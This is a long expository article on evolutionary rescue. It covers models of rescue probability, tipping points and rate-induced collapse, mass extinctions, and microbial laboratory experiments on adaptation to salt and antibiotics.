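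In *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, Holt and Gomulkiewicz simulated every individual and gene instead of using the threshold. Small populations and badly maladapted ones again died out most often, while higher fecundity and a larger supply of mutations helped populations survive. The number of genes affecting the trait made little difference, except that populations fared worse when the trait depended on a single gene. Holt and Gomulkiewicz concluded that adaptation would rarely save a species whose whole population suffers a severe, rapid change, because the populations under the strongest selection are also the closest to extinction.

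### One mutant instead of many genes

Resistance to a drug or an insecticide often comes from a single mutation. The population then consists of an old type, whose numbers shrink by a fraction r each generation, and a mutant, whose numbers grow by s − r, where s is its advantage over the old type. (From here on, r is the rate of decline, not the growth rate at the optimum as in the formulas for steady change.) Total numbers are the sum of a falling curve and a rising one, so on a logarithmic scale their path looks more like a V than a U.

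The shapes differ because the timing of adaptation differs. When adaptation involves many genes, selection is strongest immediately after the sudden change, so mean fitness rises quickly at first and more slowly later. When adaptation depends on a rare mutant, the mutant's advantage stays constant, but so few individuals carry it at first that mean fitness barely changes until it becomes common.

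Whether relying on one gene is more dangerous depends on how the two models are compared. When Uecker and colleagues matched the models for initial decline, final growth and time to reach replacement, the one-gene population fell lower. When the models instead start with equal genetic variance in fitness and the mutant is rare, the other population falls lower.

### The probability of rescue

When survival depends on one rare mutant, whether the mutant appears and spreads is a matter of luck. Three quantities determine the probability of rescue.

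One is the number of new mutants. Suppose the old type starts with N individuals. Before it disappears, N + N(1 − r) + N(1 − r)² + … individuals will have lived, which adds up to N/r. If a fraction u of them are new rescue mutants, the expected number of new mutants is M = uN/r. To this we add S, the expected number of rescue mutants already present when the environment changed. (This S has nothing to do with the S of the breeder's equation.)

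The remaining quantity is p, the chance that a single mutant founds a lasting lineage. Most mutants fail to do so, because even one that leaves 1.05 surviving offspring on average can easily leave none, and so can its few descendants. *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (Orr and Unckless, 2008) uses the approximation p = 2(s − r), or twice the mutant's surplus of offspring, which gives 10% for a surplus of 5%. But p also depends on the birth and death rates behind the mutant's growth rate. In models with continuous births and deaths, p is one minus the ratio of the mutant's death rate to its birth rate. A mutant with a birth rate of 1.1 and a death rate of 1.0 has a p of 9%. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1 it would grow equally fast, but its p would be 50%, because fewer chance deaths would occur while its lineage grew.

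If the lineages succeed or fail independently, and the number of mutants varies around its average as counts of rare events do, then the number of successful mutants averages (S + M) × p and the chance that there are none is exp(−(S + M) × p). Hence

chance of rescue = 1 − exp(−(S + M) × p)

The table takes u as one in a million, p as 0.1 and S as zero.

| N | r | New mutants expected (M) | Chance of rescue |
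|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 18% |

If ten mutants each have a 10% chance, all ten fail in more than a third of cases. A 95% chance of rescue requires about 30 mutants, which at r = 0.1 means a population of three million. In small populations, the chance of rescue is nearly proportional to N. The last row assumes that the mutant does equally well in the harsher environment. If the stress harms the mutant too, p falls along with M and the chance of rescue is below 18%.

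Most of the mutations that rescue populations arise early, because they come from the old type, which is dying out. At r = 0.1, about half arise in the first seven generations.

Uecker and colleagues trace this formula to a 1966 article by Nissen-Meyer on antibiotic treatment. They also find its form in the calculations behind Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's 1943 experiment, which tested whether bacterial mutations arise independently of stress. Experimenters grow many bacterial cultures, spread each on a plate under lethal conditions and count the colonies. The fraction of plates with any colonies is in effect a probability of rescue.

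### Existing variants and new mutations

In the formula, a mutant already present counts for as much as one that arises later. If the rescue variant had a frequency p0 before the change, the population starts with N × p0 copies and can expect N × u/r more. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, concluded that existing variation is the likelier source of rescue when

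p0 > u/r

Population size and the mutant's advantage both cancel out, provided the advantage is the same for existing and new copies. If u is one in a million and r is 0.1, existing and new mutants are equally likely to rescue the population when the mutant's initial frequency is one in 100,000. A faster decline favours existing variation because it leaves less time for new mutants to arise.

Many resistance mutations are harmful without the stress. Selection removes them while mutation replaces them, and the two balance at a frequency of about u divided by the cost. Existing copies then outnumber the expected new ones if the cost was smaller than r. For example, if the rescue variant carried a cost of 1% before the stress, the population of 100,000 in the second row of the table would start with ten copies on average. According to the formula, these copies would raise its chance of rescue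 from 10% to 67%.

That is too optimistic, because the copies are unevenly distributed among populations. A population of this size produces a new copy only about once every ten generations, and each copy may leave a small group of descendants that persists for a while. On the day of the shock, many populations therefore have no copies, while a few have dozens, far more than they need. The 2008 paper by Orr and Unckless accounts for this, and its formula gives a total chance of about 37%. The formula also lowers the fitness disadvantage at which existing and new copies are equally likely to be the source of rescue, in this case from 10% to just under 8%.

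Variants that had no effect before the change are a better source because they can drift to much higher frequencies. For a population of 10,000 that declines by 1% per generation, with u at one in a million and a mutant advantage of 3%, the 2008 paper gives these chances of rescue:

| Source of the rescue variant | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|
| New mutations only | 3.9% |
| Existing copies, previously harmful (cost 1%) | 2.2% |
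| Existing copies, previously neutral | 10.5% |

Orr and Unckless acknowledge that it is an open question how often a variant that had no effect before the environment changed restores growth.

The source of the rescue variant also affects how far the population falls. For a population of 10,000 with r = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the formulas in the 2014 paper give an average low point of about 1,400 individuals after 265 generations when the variant already existed, and 1,000 individuals after 300 generations when it had to arise. Both recoveries are faster than a naive calculation from a single copy would predict, because the rare mutants that survive are mostly those that happened to multiply quickly in their first few generations. In this example, a successful mutant's lineage grows as if it had started with 50 copies.

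### When harsher stress helps

Most effects of harsher stress reduce the chance of rescue. The old type disappears sooner and produces fewer mutants. The new optimum is further away, so fewer mutations are large enough to restore growth. And a variant that works under extreme conditions tends to have been more harmful under the old ones, so fewer copies exist when the stress begins.

The opposing effect is *competitive release*. A resistant bacterium in a crowded infection shares food and space with millions of susceptible ones. A drug that kills them quickly leaves the food and space to the resistant one, which raises its p. Whether this outweighs the loss of new mutants depends on whether resistance arises during treatment or was already present. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts M to a fifth, so if rescue relies on new mutations, p would have to rise fivefold to compensate. If resistant bacteria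 are already present, their number does not depend on r, so removing their competitors faster only helps them. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, describes the extreme case, in which the dose kills every susceptible bacterium at once and the resistant ones grow into the empty space. He regards this as more an ecological expansion than an evolutionary process.

Many models of drug treatment find that resistance is most likely to evolve at intermediate doses, which are high enough to remove the resistant strain's competitors but low enough to spare the strain itself. Uecker and colleagues cite recent modelling in which the dose most likely to produce resistance is usually near the smallest dose that works, so a dose low enough to avoid resistance would also fail to treat the infection.

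### Crowding

Theorists disagree about whether competition within a population helps or hinders rescue. In simulations by Orr and Unckless, competition made rescue less likely. Most mutants arise soon after the shock, when the population is still large and crowding leaves them little room to multiply.

Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues (2023), in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, simulated small populations with a trait controlled by 25 genes. An abrupt environmental change cut mean fitness, before accounting for crowding, to about 0.65. They simulated 1,000 populations per treatment for up to 50 generations and counted a population as rescued once its expected number of offspring per individual had stayed above one for three consecutive generations.

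| Starting population | Rescued, no crowding | Rescued, with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 individuals, high genetic diversity | 92% | 71% |
| 100 individuals, low diversity | 69% | 41% |
| 20 individuals, high diversity | 44% | 36% |
| 20 individuals, low diversity | 24% | 16% |

Crowding did the most damage to the larger populations, which earlier theory had considered fairly safe. Rescue by this measure was not always permanent. Of the large, diverse populations that were rescued, 4% later died out without crowding and 12% with it. Populations heading for extinction also lost genetic variation at an increasing rate. In the final generation they lost an average of 17% of what remained, and by then adaptation had practically stopped. Conservation biologists call this feedback between falling numbers and falling variation an *extinction vortex*.

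Bell argues the opposite, that a density-regulated population should recover more easily because its members reproduce faster once numbers are low. Vinton and Vasseur (2020), in *Evolutionary tracking is determined by differential selection on demographic rates and density dependence*, likewise cite theory in which this faster reproduction leaves a larger population after the change.

Much of the conflict arises because the comparisons hold different things constant. In the simulations by Nordstrom and colleagues, crowding lowers reproduction by about 30% at 100 individuals and by 7% at 20, and never raises it above the level of the uncrowded populations. Among populations that settle at the same size in good times, however, those with stronger regulation benefit more when their numbers fall, and they persist better. A field biologist would need to know how fast the species reproduces when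 it is rare.

Some species reproduce more slowly when they are rare, for example because individuals cannot find mates. This is called an *Allee effect*. If it is strong, the population shrinks below a certain size even in a suitable environment, and the critical size in Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model becomes a real threshold.

Relief from crowding can also change generation time. *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* (Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater, 2024) found in simulations that this effect changed the rate of steady environmental change a population could tolerate more than tenfold, but had no significant effect on the largest sudden shift it could survive. This is likely because a change in generation time speeds up or slows down both decline and adaptation after a sudden shift, whereas the speed of a steadily moving optimum doesn't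 depend on generation time.

### Mating

In species with two copies of each gene, a new rescue variant first appears in individuals that carry one copy. If one copy raises fitness above one, the formula changes little, except that the population holds twice as many gene copies. If both copies are necessary, the variant has to become fairly common before any individual benefits, and by then the population may be gone. Self-fertilisation produces individuals with two copies sooner and allows an isolated plant to set seed without a partner. But when inbred offspring are unhealthy, selection can favour self-fertilisation while the population declines, which theorists call *evolutionary suicide*.

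When rescue requires two mutations together, sex can bring them into one individual, but mating with the old type can separate them again in the next generation. A slow decline allows more mutants to arise, but it also leaves more old-type partners, so the combination breaks up more often and the mutants can have a harder time spreading.

### Dispersal and repeated shocks

A shock rarely hits a whole species at once. In the usual models of dispersal, habitat patches deteriorate one after another. Populations in the intact patches remain large and keep producing mutants, some of which move to the deteriorated patches and grow there. Uecker and colleagues report that dispersal mostly makes rescue more likely in these models, especially when the deteriorated habitat is very harsh for the original type and patches deteriorate at long intervals.

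Too much movement can undo the benefit, because it sends individuals into places where they die and may scatter the few carriers of a locally useful variant. Immigrants without the variant can also dilute it, although Bell expects this to matter only at very high rates of dispersal, because selection under severe stress is so strong. If all the patches deteriorate at once, earlier isolation may be an advantage. In a small, isolated population, a mildly harmful variant can spread by chance to every individual, and that variant may be the one needed in the new environment.

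A second shock is much more dangerous if it comes before the population has recovered from the first. Suppose a population of a million has shrunk to 1,000 when a different stress arrives, one that calls for a different mutation. With r, u and p as in the first row of the rescue table, and no suitable variants present, the chance of a second rescue is about 0.1%. If the stress came after full recovery, the chance would again be 63%. Cancer researchers want to exploit this difference with "two-strike" therapy, now in clinical trials, in which doctors change the drug when the tumour is small instead of waiting for it to regrow.

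A population that recovers its full numbers may still be vulnerable, because it descends from few survivors and has lost variation. But it may also have survived because of a high mutation rate, which would help it again. Bell noted in 2017 that theorists had hardly explored these possibilities. Models of consecutive changes and repeated crashes now exist, but they give no general rule. The prospects are better when the same stress returns at a slightly higher level. A mutation that protects against one dose often gives some protection against the next, so a population may adapt step by step to a level that would have killed it if imposed all at once.

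Variation in the severity of a stress can raise or lower the chance of rescue. Suppose a population of a million declines either at a constant rate r of 0.5 or at a rate that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 throughout. The average chance of rescue is 18% with the constant rate and 26% with the variable one, because slow declines produce many more mutants. Around an average r of 0.05, where rescue is already likely, the same proportional variation lowers the chance slightly, from 86% to 85%.

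### The prospects of small populations

The early models predicted that rescue was unlikely. In the example with previously neutral variants, new mutations saved the population less than 4% of the time, even though it declined by only 1% per generation. Orr and Unckless concluded that adaptation to a sudden change is difficult unless the population is very large or its fitness falls only slightly below one. They expected fruit flies to survive such a change far more often than Florida panthers, simply because there are many more flies.

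They also pointed out that they had considered only one or a few genes. If a mutation in any of 50 genes could rescue the population of 10,000 in the first rescue table, its chance of rescue would be 39% instead of 1%. A higher mutation rate also raises the chance of rescue, up to the point where the accompanying harmful mutations cancel the gain.

Later models add ways for smaller populations to survive. Plasticity can slow the decline while selection acts. If it lowers r from 0.5 to 0.1, five times as many mutants arise. Patches that deteriorate late serve as refuges. Uecker and colleagues cite a model of *indirect evolutionary rescue*, in which a predator avoids extinction because its prey evolves.

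These models suggest that a wider range of populations could survive, but most of them assume particular conditions without estimating how often those conditions occur. Making the models more realistic can raise or lower the predicted chance of survival, as the simulations with crowding show. Bell gives another example, in which two similar species share a habitat that one used to fill. Their combined chance of producing a resistant variant is unchanged, but the variant may arise in only one of them, and the other then dies out. The early pessimism still holds for a small, isolated population that suffers a severe shock and has no useful variants to start with.

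## Sudden collapse when change is too fast: populations, communities and the biosphere

In the standard model of steady change, a population's growth rate falls smoothly as the optimum moves faster, reaching zero at the critical rate. In other models, a population can grow well at one speed of change and be certain to die out at a slightly higher one.

### When selection weakens far from the optimum

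The smooth decline depends on the shape of the fitness curve. With the standard bell-shaped curve, whose logarithm is a parabola, selection keeps strengthening as the lag grows. Evolution can therefore match any speed of the optimum at some lag, though the population may not survive a lag that large. Osmond and Klausmeier (2017) pointed out in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment* that all existing predictions of critical rates in effect assumed this curve.

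Real curves may flatten out because birth rates cannot fall below zero. Once an individual is too badly matched to have any young, a worse match cannot reduce its births further. Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue*, give an example in which individuals die at a constant rate of 0.1 and births follow a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1 and a width of 1. The growth rate is births minus deaths, and the population shrinks when this rate is negative. The growth rate curve is steepest one unit from the optimum and flattens beyond that. Because the speed of evolution is the genetic variance (1 in the example) multiplied by the steepness, the trait can evolve no faster than 0.61 units per unit of time.

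| Speed of the optimum | Settled lag | Long-run growth rate | Lag from which the population cannot catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.85 | above 1.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.74 | above 1.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.57 | above 1.11 |
| 0.62 | none | −0.10 | any |

Between the last two rows, the long-run growth rate jumps from well above zero to below it without taking any value in between. Osmond and Klausmeier call this an *evolutionary tipping point*. At 0.62 the optimum moves slightly faster than the population can ever evolve, so the lag grows without limit and births eventually stop. But a population that starts on the optimum keeps growing for about 32 units of time, roughly three average lifetimes, before it begins to shrink.

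Measurements taken near the optimum would not reveal the danger of sudden collapse. A parabola with the same peak and curvature at the top predicts a lag of 0.30 at the slowest speed in the table, close to the actual 0.32. But it predicts a critical rate of 1.34, more than twice the speed at which the population collapses.

Slowing the change afterwards may not save the population. Suppose the optimum moves at 0.50 and a few unusually bad years push the lag to 1.6. The population is still growing, at a rate of 0.18, but it can no longer catch up at that speed and will die out unless the optimum slows to below 0.44. Once the lag reaches 3, the optimum would have to slow to about 0.03. Ecologists call this dependence on past conditions *hysteresis*, and they use *extinction debt* for extinctions that past change has already made likely.

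Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and this slowing can serve as a warning. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) reports that it worked in laboratory yeast, whose numbers fluctuated more widely and for longer near collapse. Osmond and Klausmeier tested such general-purpose signals on evolutionary tipping points and found that they had little power to detect imminent extinction and required data that are hard to collect. One likely difficulty is that the lag between a trait and its optimum is the quantity that loses stability, so a biologist would have to measure both over many generations, whereas counting individuals is enough for the yeast. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a conference abstract, reports that adding body size to counts gave more accurate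 warnings in experimental data, though not for evolutionary tipping points.

Biologists do not know how often wild populations face such tipping points, because they have little evidence about fitness far from the optimum. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, cite work suggesting that for the seasonal timing of life events, the fitness curve departs strongly from a parabola. Plantae's *Can plants adapt quickly enough to keep up with climate change?* describes a field experiment in which plant populations evolved rapidly but often still died out at the warmest sites. It presents this as a sign of tipping points, but populations that had passed an ordinary critical rate would also have died out.

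How suddenly a population collapses also depends on how the species reproduces. In the sexual model that Garnier and colleagues analysed, the lag stays moderate until the speed passes the limit, then grows without bound. A population that starts too far behind never catches up, even if the speed is below the limit. In their asexual model, the lag and the genetic variance both grow steadily as the speed approaches the limit, and the starting lag hardly matters. According to their formulas, the average growth rate of an asexual population falls smoothly as the speed increases, so there would be more warning before a collapse. That warning has limited value, because the asexual model assumes an infinite population, and Hall and colleagues found that finite asexual populations can collapse sooner than such theory predicts.

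Crowding can also create a tipping point, even when the fitness curve is a parabola. Klausmeier and colleagues modelled a population in which crowding multiplies the deaths caused by a poor match to the environment. Selection is then stronger in a dense population, which keeps the lag small and the population dense. In their example, a population in an unchanging environment settles at a density of 9, in arbitrary units, and the usual formula gives a critical rate of 1.34. A dense population can survive rates up to 2.24, two thirds faster, and just below that limit it still has a density of more than 4. Above the limit, falling numbers weaken selection, the lag grows, and numbers fall further. Between these two rates, a dense population persists but one that starts sparse and badly adapted dies out. This feedback does not occur if crowding reduces births instead of raising deaths.

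### The amount of change and its speed

Physicists and ecologists call a broader class of sudden failures *rate-induced tipping*. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) distinguishes it from collapses caused by crossing a fixed environmental limit or by a random shock. In rate-induced tipping, a stable state exists throughout the change, but it moves faster than the system can follow. The system would have survived the same change if it had happened slowly.

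Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, connected this idea with evolutionary rescue in a model of two equations. One gives the average trait, which moves towards the optimum by 0.2% of the lag in each time step, so that the adaptation time is 500 steps. The other gives the population's numbers, n, which change at the rate

growth rate = 1 − lag² − 2 + 3n − n²

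The terms containing n make growth negative when the population is very crowded or very sparse. With no lag, numbers settle at 2.62 units, but a population below 0.38 units dies out even though it is perfectly adapted. As the lag increases, the size at which numbers settle falls and the minimum viable size rises. The two sizes meet at 1.5 units when the lag is about 1.1. Beyond that lag, a population of any size shrinks, so one that still has more than half its original numbers soon disappears.

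Arnscheidt and Rothman moved the optimum from 5 to 8 at constant speed and then left it there. When the move took 1,200 steps, the population declined and recovered. When it took 1,000 steps, the population died out, although the final environment was the same and would have supported a full-sized population. The outcomes differ because the lag reached about 1.1, right at the limit, during the slower move and 1.3 during the faster one.

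They then looked for the fastest survivable change over a wide range of durations. The table gives approximate values calculated from their equations.

| Duration of the change (steps) | Largest survivable movement of the optimum | Speed of that movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0.0035 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 0.0022 |
| 50,000 | 112 | 0.0022 |

When the change takes 5 or 50 steps, the population hardly adapts, so the lag is nearly the full distance the optimum moves, and survival depends on that distance. A change over 5 steps is therefore no more dangerous than one of the same size over 50, although it is ten times as fast. When the change lasts much longer than the adaptation time, the lag settles at the distance the optimum moves in 500 steps, and survival depends only on the speed. Around 500 steps, survival depends on both speed and total distance.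 A report that gives only the speed or only the size of an environmental change can therefore be misleading unless it also gives the duration relative to the adaptation time.

Arnscheidt and Rothman describe evolutionary rescue and rate-induced extinction as opposite outcomes of the same process, since in their model a population that selection fails to rescue has tipped. This is largely a new name for a known outcome, as populations in Lynch and Lande's model also died out when the optimum moved faster than they could adapt. The relation between the amount and speed of change is more useful because it puts sudden shocks and steady trends on one scale.

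A population's minimum viable size determines whether its collapse is permanent. Arnscheidt and Rothman included one because real populations have one and because extinction is not a definite event without it. They expect that fast enough environmental change would make growth negative even without a minimum. *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) studies this issue in a predator-prey model. In an earlier version with no minimum size, the crash was temporary because even a tiny remnant could grow back, and the population went extinct only when random fluctuations were added. With a strong Allee effect, which makes small populations shrink, extinction becomes a stable state and the crash is permanent.

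The two equations treat the population as a single average, assume that evolution always raises fitness, and contain no chance events. Arnscheidt and Rothman therefore simulated individuals that reproduce asexually and contribute to a shared resource on which everyone's births depend. Contributing raises an individual's risk of death, but those that contribute more also compete better for the resource. One newborn in a thousand differs from its parent by one step in how much it contributes. No rule drives evolution towards an optimum. The population splits into several coexisting types, each affecting the conditions under which the others evolve.

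Once the community had stabilised, the researchers increased the cost of contributing thirteenfold. Some types survived when the increase was slow, but the whole community died out when it was fast. Across about 20,000 simulations, survival again had a sharp limit set by the total amount of change when the change was shorter than the adaptation time, roughly 20,000 steps in this model. For longer changes, the limiting speed levelled off but was less sharply defined, and populations facing the same change sometimes survived and sometimes did not. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) likewise argues that when a system fluctuates chaotically, a range of tipping probabilities describes it better than a single critical value. Small populations in the community simulations were also inherently vulnerable, because few individuals produce little of the shared resource, so the simulations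 do not test what happens without that vulnerability.

In the two-equation model, a population can survive any amount of change if the change is slow enough. Klausmeier and colleagues add a limit by making the new environment poorer even for individuals perfectly adapted to it. In their example, a population that begins at an environmental value of 0 can survive without evolving up to a value of about 0.69, and cannot survive beyond 1.33 however much it evolves. The speed of change therefore affects survival only when the final value lies between these two. When they moved the environment to 1, populations with high genetic variance stayed abundant, but those with a hundredth of that variance declined for a period, during which random deaths could have wiped them out.

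A similar lower limit appears in a model without evolution. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) models a population that has to disperse to keep up with its moving habitat. In the worked example, the population survived any move of up to about 30 units of distance, however fast, but went extinct when the habitat moved farther than that and faster than a critical speed.

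Halving the speed of a dangerous change may not give reasonable protection. Earlier work had usually looked for a critical rate from one particular starting state. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) considered networks of many interacting species more broadly and found that slowing the change may not always prevent collapse, and that in such cases only a rate of practically zero does. A critical rate calculated for a population that starts in good condition may be far too high for one that starts in poor condition.

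### Collapse and rescue among interacting species

Interactions with other species can cause a rate-induced collapse. *When very slow is too fast* (Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel, 2019) models predators and prey that do not evolve. The prey can crash if the environment changes too quickly, depending on the system's starting state. Raising the rate of change tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.06, moved the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, so some populations that would have survived the slower change became vulnerable.

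Evolution in one species can prevent the collapse of another. Arnscheidt and Rothman describe a later model by Vanselow and colleagues in which the predator's adaptation saves the prey. In a model of gradual change, Osmond (2018, *Adaptive challenges*) found that predators can also help prey keep up with a changing environment. A forecast for one species that leaves out its enemies can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In their review of such models, Klausmeier and colleagues conclude that competition, predation and cooperation can each help or harm, depending, for example, on which life stage the interaction affects. They found no model that combined a moving optimum with cooperation between species.

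An experiment with yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* also gave mixed results. According to Monash University's *New study reveals evolution's role in ecosystem stability and tipping points*, researchers let mixed communities evolve for 4,000 generations and compared their stability before and after. Communities collapsed at an earlier point when the two species had evolved into stronger competitors, and at a later point when the microbes had evolved to withstand environmental stress. A community's tipping point therefore changes as its species evolve, so a manager cannot rely on measuring it once.

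Sometimes a community recovers from a stress that would otherwise have destroyed it, because several of its species adapt. Biologists call this *community rescue*. *Community rescue in experimental metacommunities* (Low-Décarie et al., 2015) demonstrated it in soil microbes exposed to a herbicide. After a lethal dose, communities recovered most often if they had already experienced weaker doses and if dispersal had connected them with other communities. Some previously rare species came to dominate, so the recovered community had a different composition from the original. Unlike the rescue of a single population, community rescue can restore total biomass even as some species are lost.

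These experiments provide little evidence about critical speeds. Klausmeier and colleagues note that most experiments on communities impose an abrupt change and few impose a gradual one. In one of the few they list, the environment warmed slowly and coevolution limited how long a virus persisted. The predicted effects of the speed of change on communities therefore remain largely untested.

### Mass extinctions and the carbon cycle

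In each of the five largest mass extinctions of the past 542 million years, more than three quarters of species disappeared. The end-Permian extinction, the worst of them, eliminated as many as 94%. The palaeontologist Norman Newell suggested in 1963 that such extinctions occur when the environment changes too quickly for life to adapt. Geologists can partly test this idea, because large disturbances of the carbon cycle alter the ratio of carbon isotopes in ancient limestones and similar deposits.

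Rothman (2017), in *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system*, estimated the mass of carbon involved in 31 such disturbances and how long each one lasted. He proposed that a long disturbance leads to mass extinction if it exceeds a critical rate, and a brief one if it exceeds a critical size. Most of the 31 stayed below the threshold. According to MIT's *Mathematics predicts sixth mass extinction*, four of the five great extinctions exceeded it, the end-Permian by the most.

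The pattern matches the one in Arnscheidt and Rothman's model, and they suggest that the shared scaling could make it possible to compare today's rapid changes with much slower ones in the past. But many systems without any evolution behave this way. A leaking bucket overflows if someone quickly pours in more than it can hold, while a slow flow fills it only if water enters faster than it leaks out. Rothman derived the critical rate from a limit that the conservation of mass places on the carbon cycle, without using any measurement of how fast species evolve. The geological threshold could therefore be the point where the oceans and atmosphere become unstable, with species dying from the severity of what follows. Rothman's 2019 model of the carbon cycle's own response to a disturbance fits this explanation, and he told MIT News that once the threshold is passed, "how we got there may not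 matter".

The evidence for the threshold is suggestive but thin. Only five of the disturbances coincide with great extinctions, and one of the five does not fit. It is also unclear whether the disturbances caused the extinctions or the reverse, since the death of most marine life would itself disrupt the carbon cycle. The end-Cretaceous extinction, which killed the dinosaurs, coincided with an asteroid impact, so the carbon released then may have been only part of the cause.

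These doubts affect the paper's best-known conclusion, that human activity will probably have added roughly the critical amount of carbon to the oceans by 2100. GlobalSpec's *Is a Sixth 'Mass Extinction' on the Way?* gives this amount as about 310 billion tonnes. Rothman calculated it from the critical rate for slow events and an estimate of the duration that separates slow events from fast ones. If that duration were twice as long, the critical amount would double. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of when the danger rises, and crossing it would not cause mass extinction in the same year.

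### The claim about human societies

Arnscheidt and Rothman suggest that a vast range of evolving systems, including human societies, could be subject to rate-induced collapse. For the biosphere, they imagine two episodes of warming of the same size, one fast enough to cause a mass extinction and the other slow enough for life to adapt. For societies, they imagine a degree of warming that would destroy civilisation if it happened over two years but not if it were spread over 200. They present no data on any society. The thought experiment makes it plausible that speed matters, but it does not establish a sharp threshold, as they acknowledge for the biosphere. They also give no adaptation time for a society, and without one their scaling cannot be used to determine whether a given change is dangerous because of its size or its speed.

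## Laboratory tests of rescue and of the rate of change

In 1887 William Dallinger described cultures of protists (single-celled organisms with a nucleus) that he had warmed gradually, because faster warming killed them. Uecker and colleagues list this among the earliest known evolution experiments. Most later tests of rescue have also used microbes, because they breed fast enough for a researcher to expose hundreds of populations to a crisis and count how many survive.

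### Yeast in salt

In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model of sudden change in yeast. They moved populations of various sizes into very salty medium, where numbers fell and then recovered along the predicted U-shaped curve. They then used the model to estimate the share of resistant cells at transfer from the shape of the curve. This estimate agreed with a separate one they made by growing cells on plates.

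They could use the same share to predict how small a population could be before rescue became unlikely. The limit lies near the size at which a population contains one resistant cell on average. If one cell in 100,000 were resistant, for example, the limit would be about 100,000 cells. If every resistant cell founds a lasting lineage, the rescue formula gives a 63% chance of survival at the limit, 10% at a tenth of that size and practically 100% at ten times that size. Guillaume Martin and colleagues later showed that survival in the yeast data rose with population size as the formula predicts.

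Those yeast populations relied on resistant cells they already had. Bell's review describes a 2010 experiment by Samani and Bell that tested adaptation through new mutations instead. Each population started from a single clone, and the culture vessels differed in size. The researchers raised the salt concentration step by step until resistant cells appeared in substantial numbers, then measured growth at a concentration that almost stopped the ancestor from growing. Larger populations grew faster at this concentration because they had produced more mutations and more powerful ones.

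Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to a range of streptomycin doses. All the treated populations declined at first, and those that declined least were the most likely to recover. Large populations evolved resistance to a lethal dose more often than small ones, and populations founded by several clones did so more often than those founded by one.

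### Gradual and abrupt change

In 2011 Bell and Gonzalez studied how rescue depends on the speed of change and on movement between populations. Each well of a laboratory plate held its own yeast population, and the salt concentration increased across the plate. On some plates they moved 5% of each population between wells in every growth cycle. Rescues at the salty edge of the yeast's range were about twice as frequent on those plates as on plates with isolated wells, probably because cells adapted to one level of salt can already grow in a slightly saltier well. Moving cells one step up the gradient helped more than scattering them across the plate.

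When Bell and Gonzalez then moved yeast abruptly into lethal conditions, populations that had lived through gradual deterioration survived more often. Accounts differ on how much dispersal helped at this stage. Bell reports little effect, whereas Uecker and colleagues describe a pronounced benefit when the abrupt change followed a long period of constant conditions.

With enough immigrants, a population's survival can stop depending on the speed of change. In 2008 Perron and colleagues exposed *Pseudomonas* populations to the antibiotic rifampicin while adding different numbers of bacteria from an untreated source. Populations without immigrants often died out. Those with a few immigrants survived more often when the dose rose slowly. When there were at least as many immigrants as cells carried over from one growth cycle to the next, every population survived, regardless of how fast the dose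 rose.

In experiments, protists, algae and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) have also survived better under slower or smaller changes. But milder stress does not always prepare a population for severe stress. For *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, Gonzalez and Bell (2013) kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species at various tolerable salt concentrations for about 100 generations, then moved them to 150 grams per litre, which killed their ancestors. Populations from saltier conditions survived more often in baker's yeast but less often in its wild relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. Bell tentatively attributes the difference to baker's yeast's greater initial tolerance of salt. A tolerant species stays numerous under moderate stress and keeps producing mutants, while a sensitive one declines before it gains much resistance.

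Earlier stress prepares populations even less well for a different kind of stress. Bell describes algae that, after adapting to one hostile environment, died out more often in another than algae from benign conditions did. Yeast that had survived starvation were more likely to die out immediately under a new stress, but those that survived the first phase were more likely to recover afterwards. Temporary relief can also do harm. Fewer phage populations survived gradual warming when researchers returned them to their original temperature from time to time.

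### Genetic paths that fast change closes

Gradual change keeps more individuals alive for longer, which gives a useful mutation more chances to arise. In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) exposed more than 1,200 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to rifampicin, raising the dose suddenly, at a moderate speed or gradually. According to Bell, very few populations survived the sudden increase and most survived the gradual one, with the moderate treatment in between. The experiment is a clear case of rate-induced collapse.

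Resistance to rifampicin often comes from mutations in the genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies a cell's genes into RNA. The few survivors of the sudden treatment had a single mutation in one of these genes, while survivors of the gradual treatment usually had two or more mutations.

To find out what each mutation contributed, the researchers engineered strains with neither, one, or both of the mutations found in each double mutant. According to the University of Washington, some mutations gave an advantage only at low doses and could not save a population at the highest ones. But a lineage with such a mutation could gain another, and the two together let it survive the highest doses. Because the mutations interacted strongly, the most resistant type could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones.

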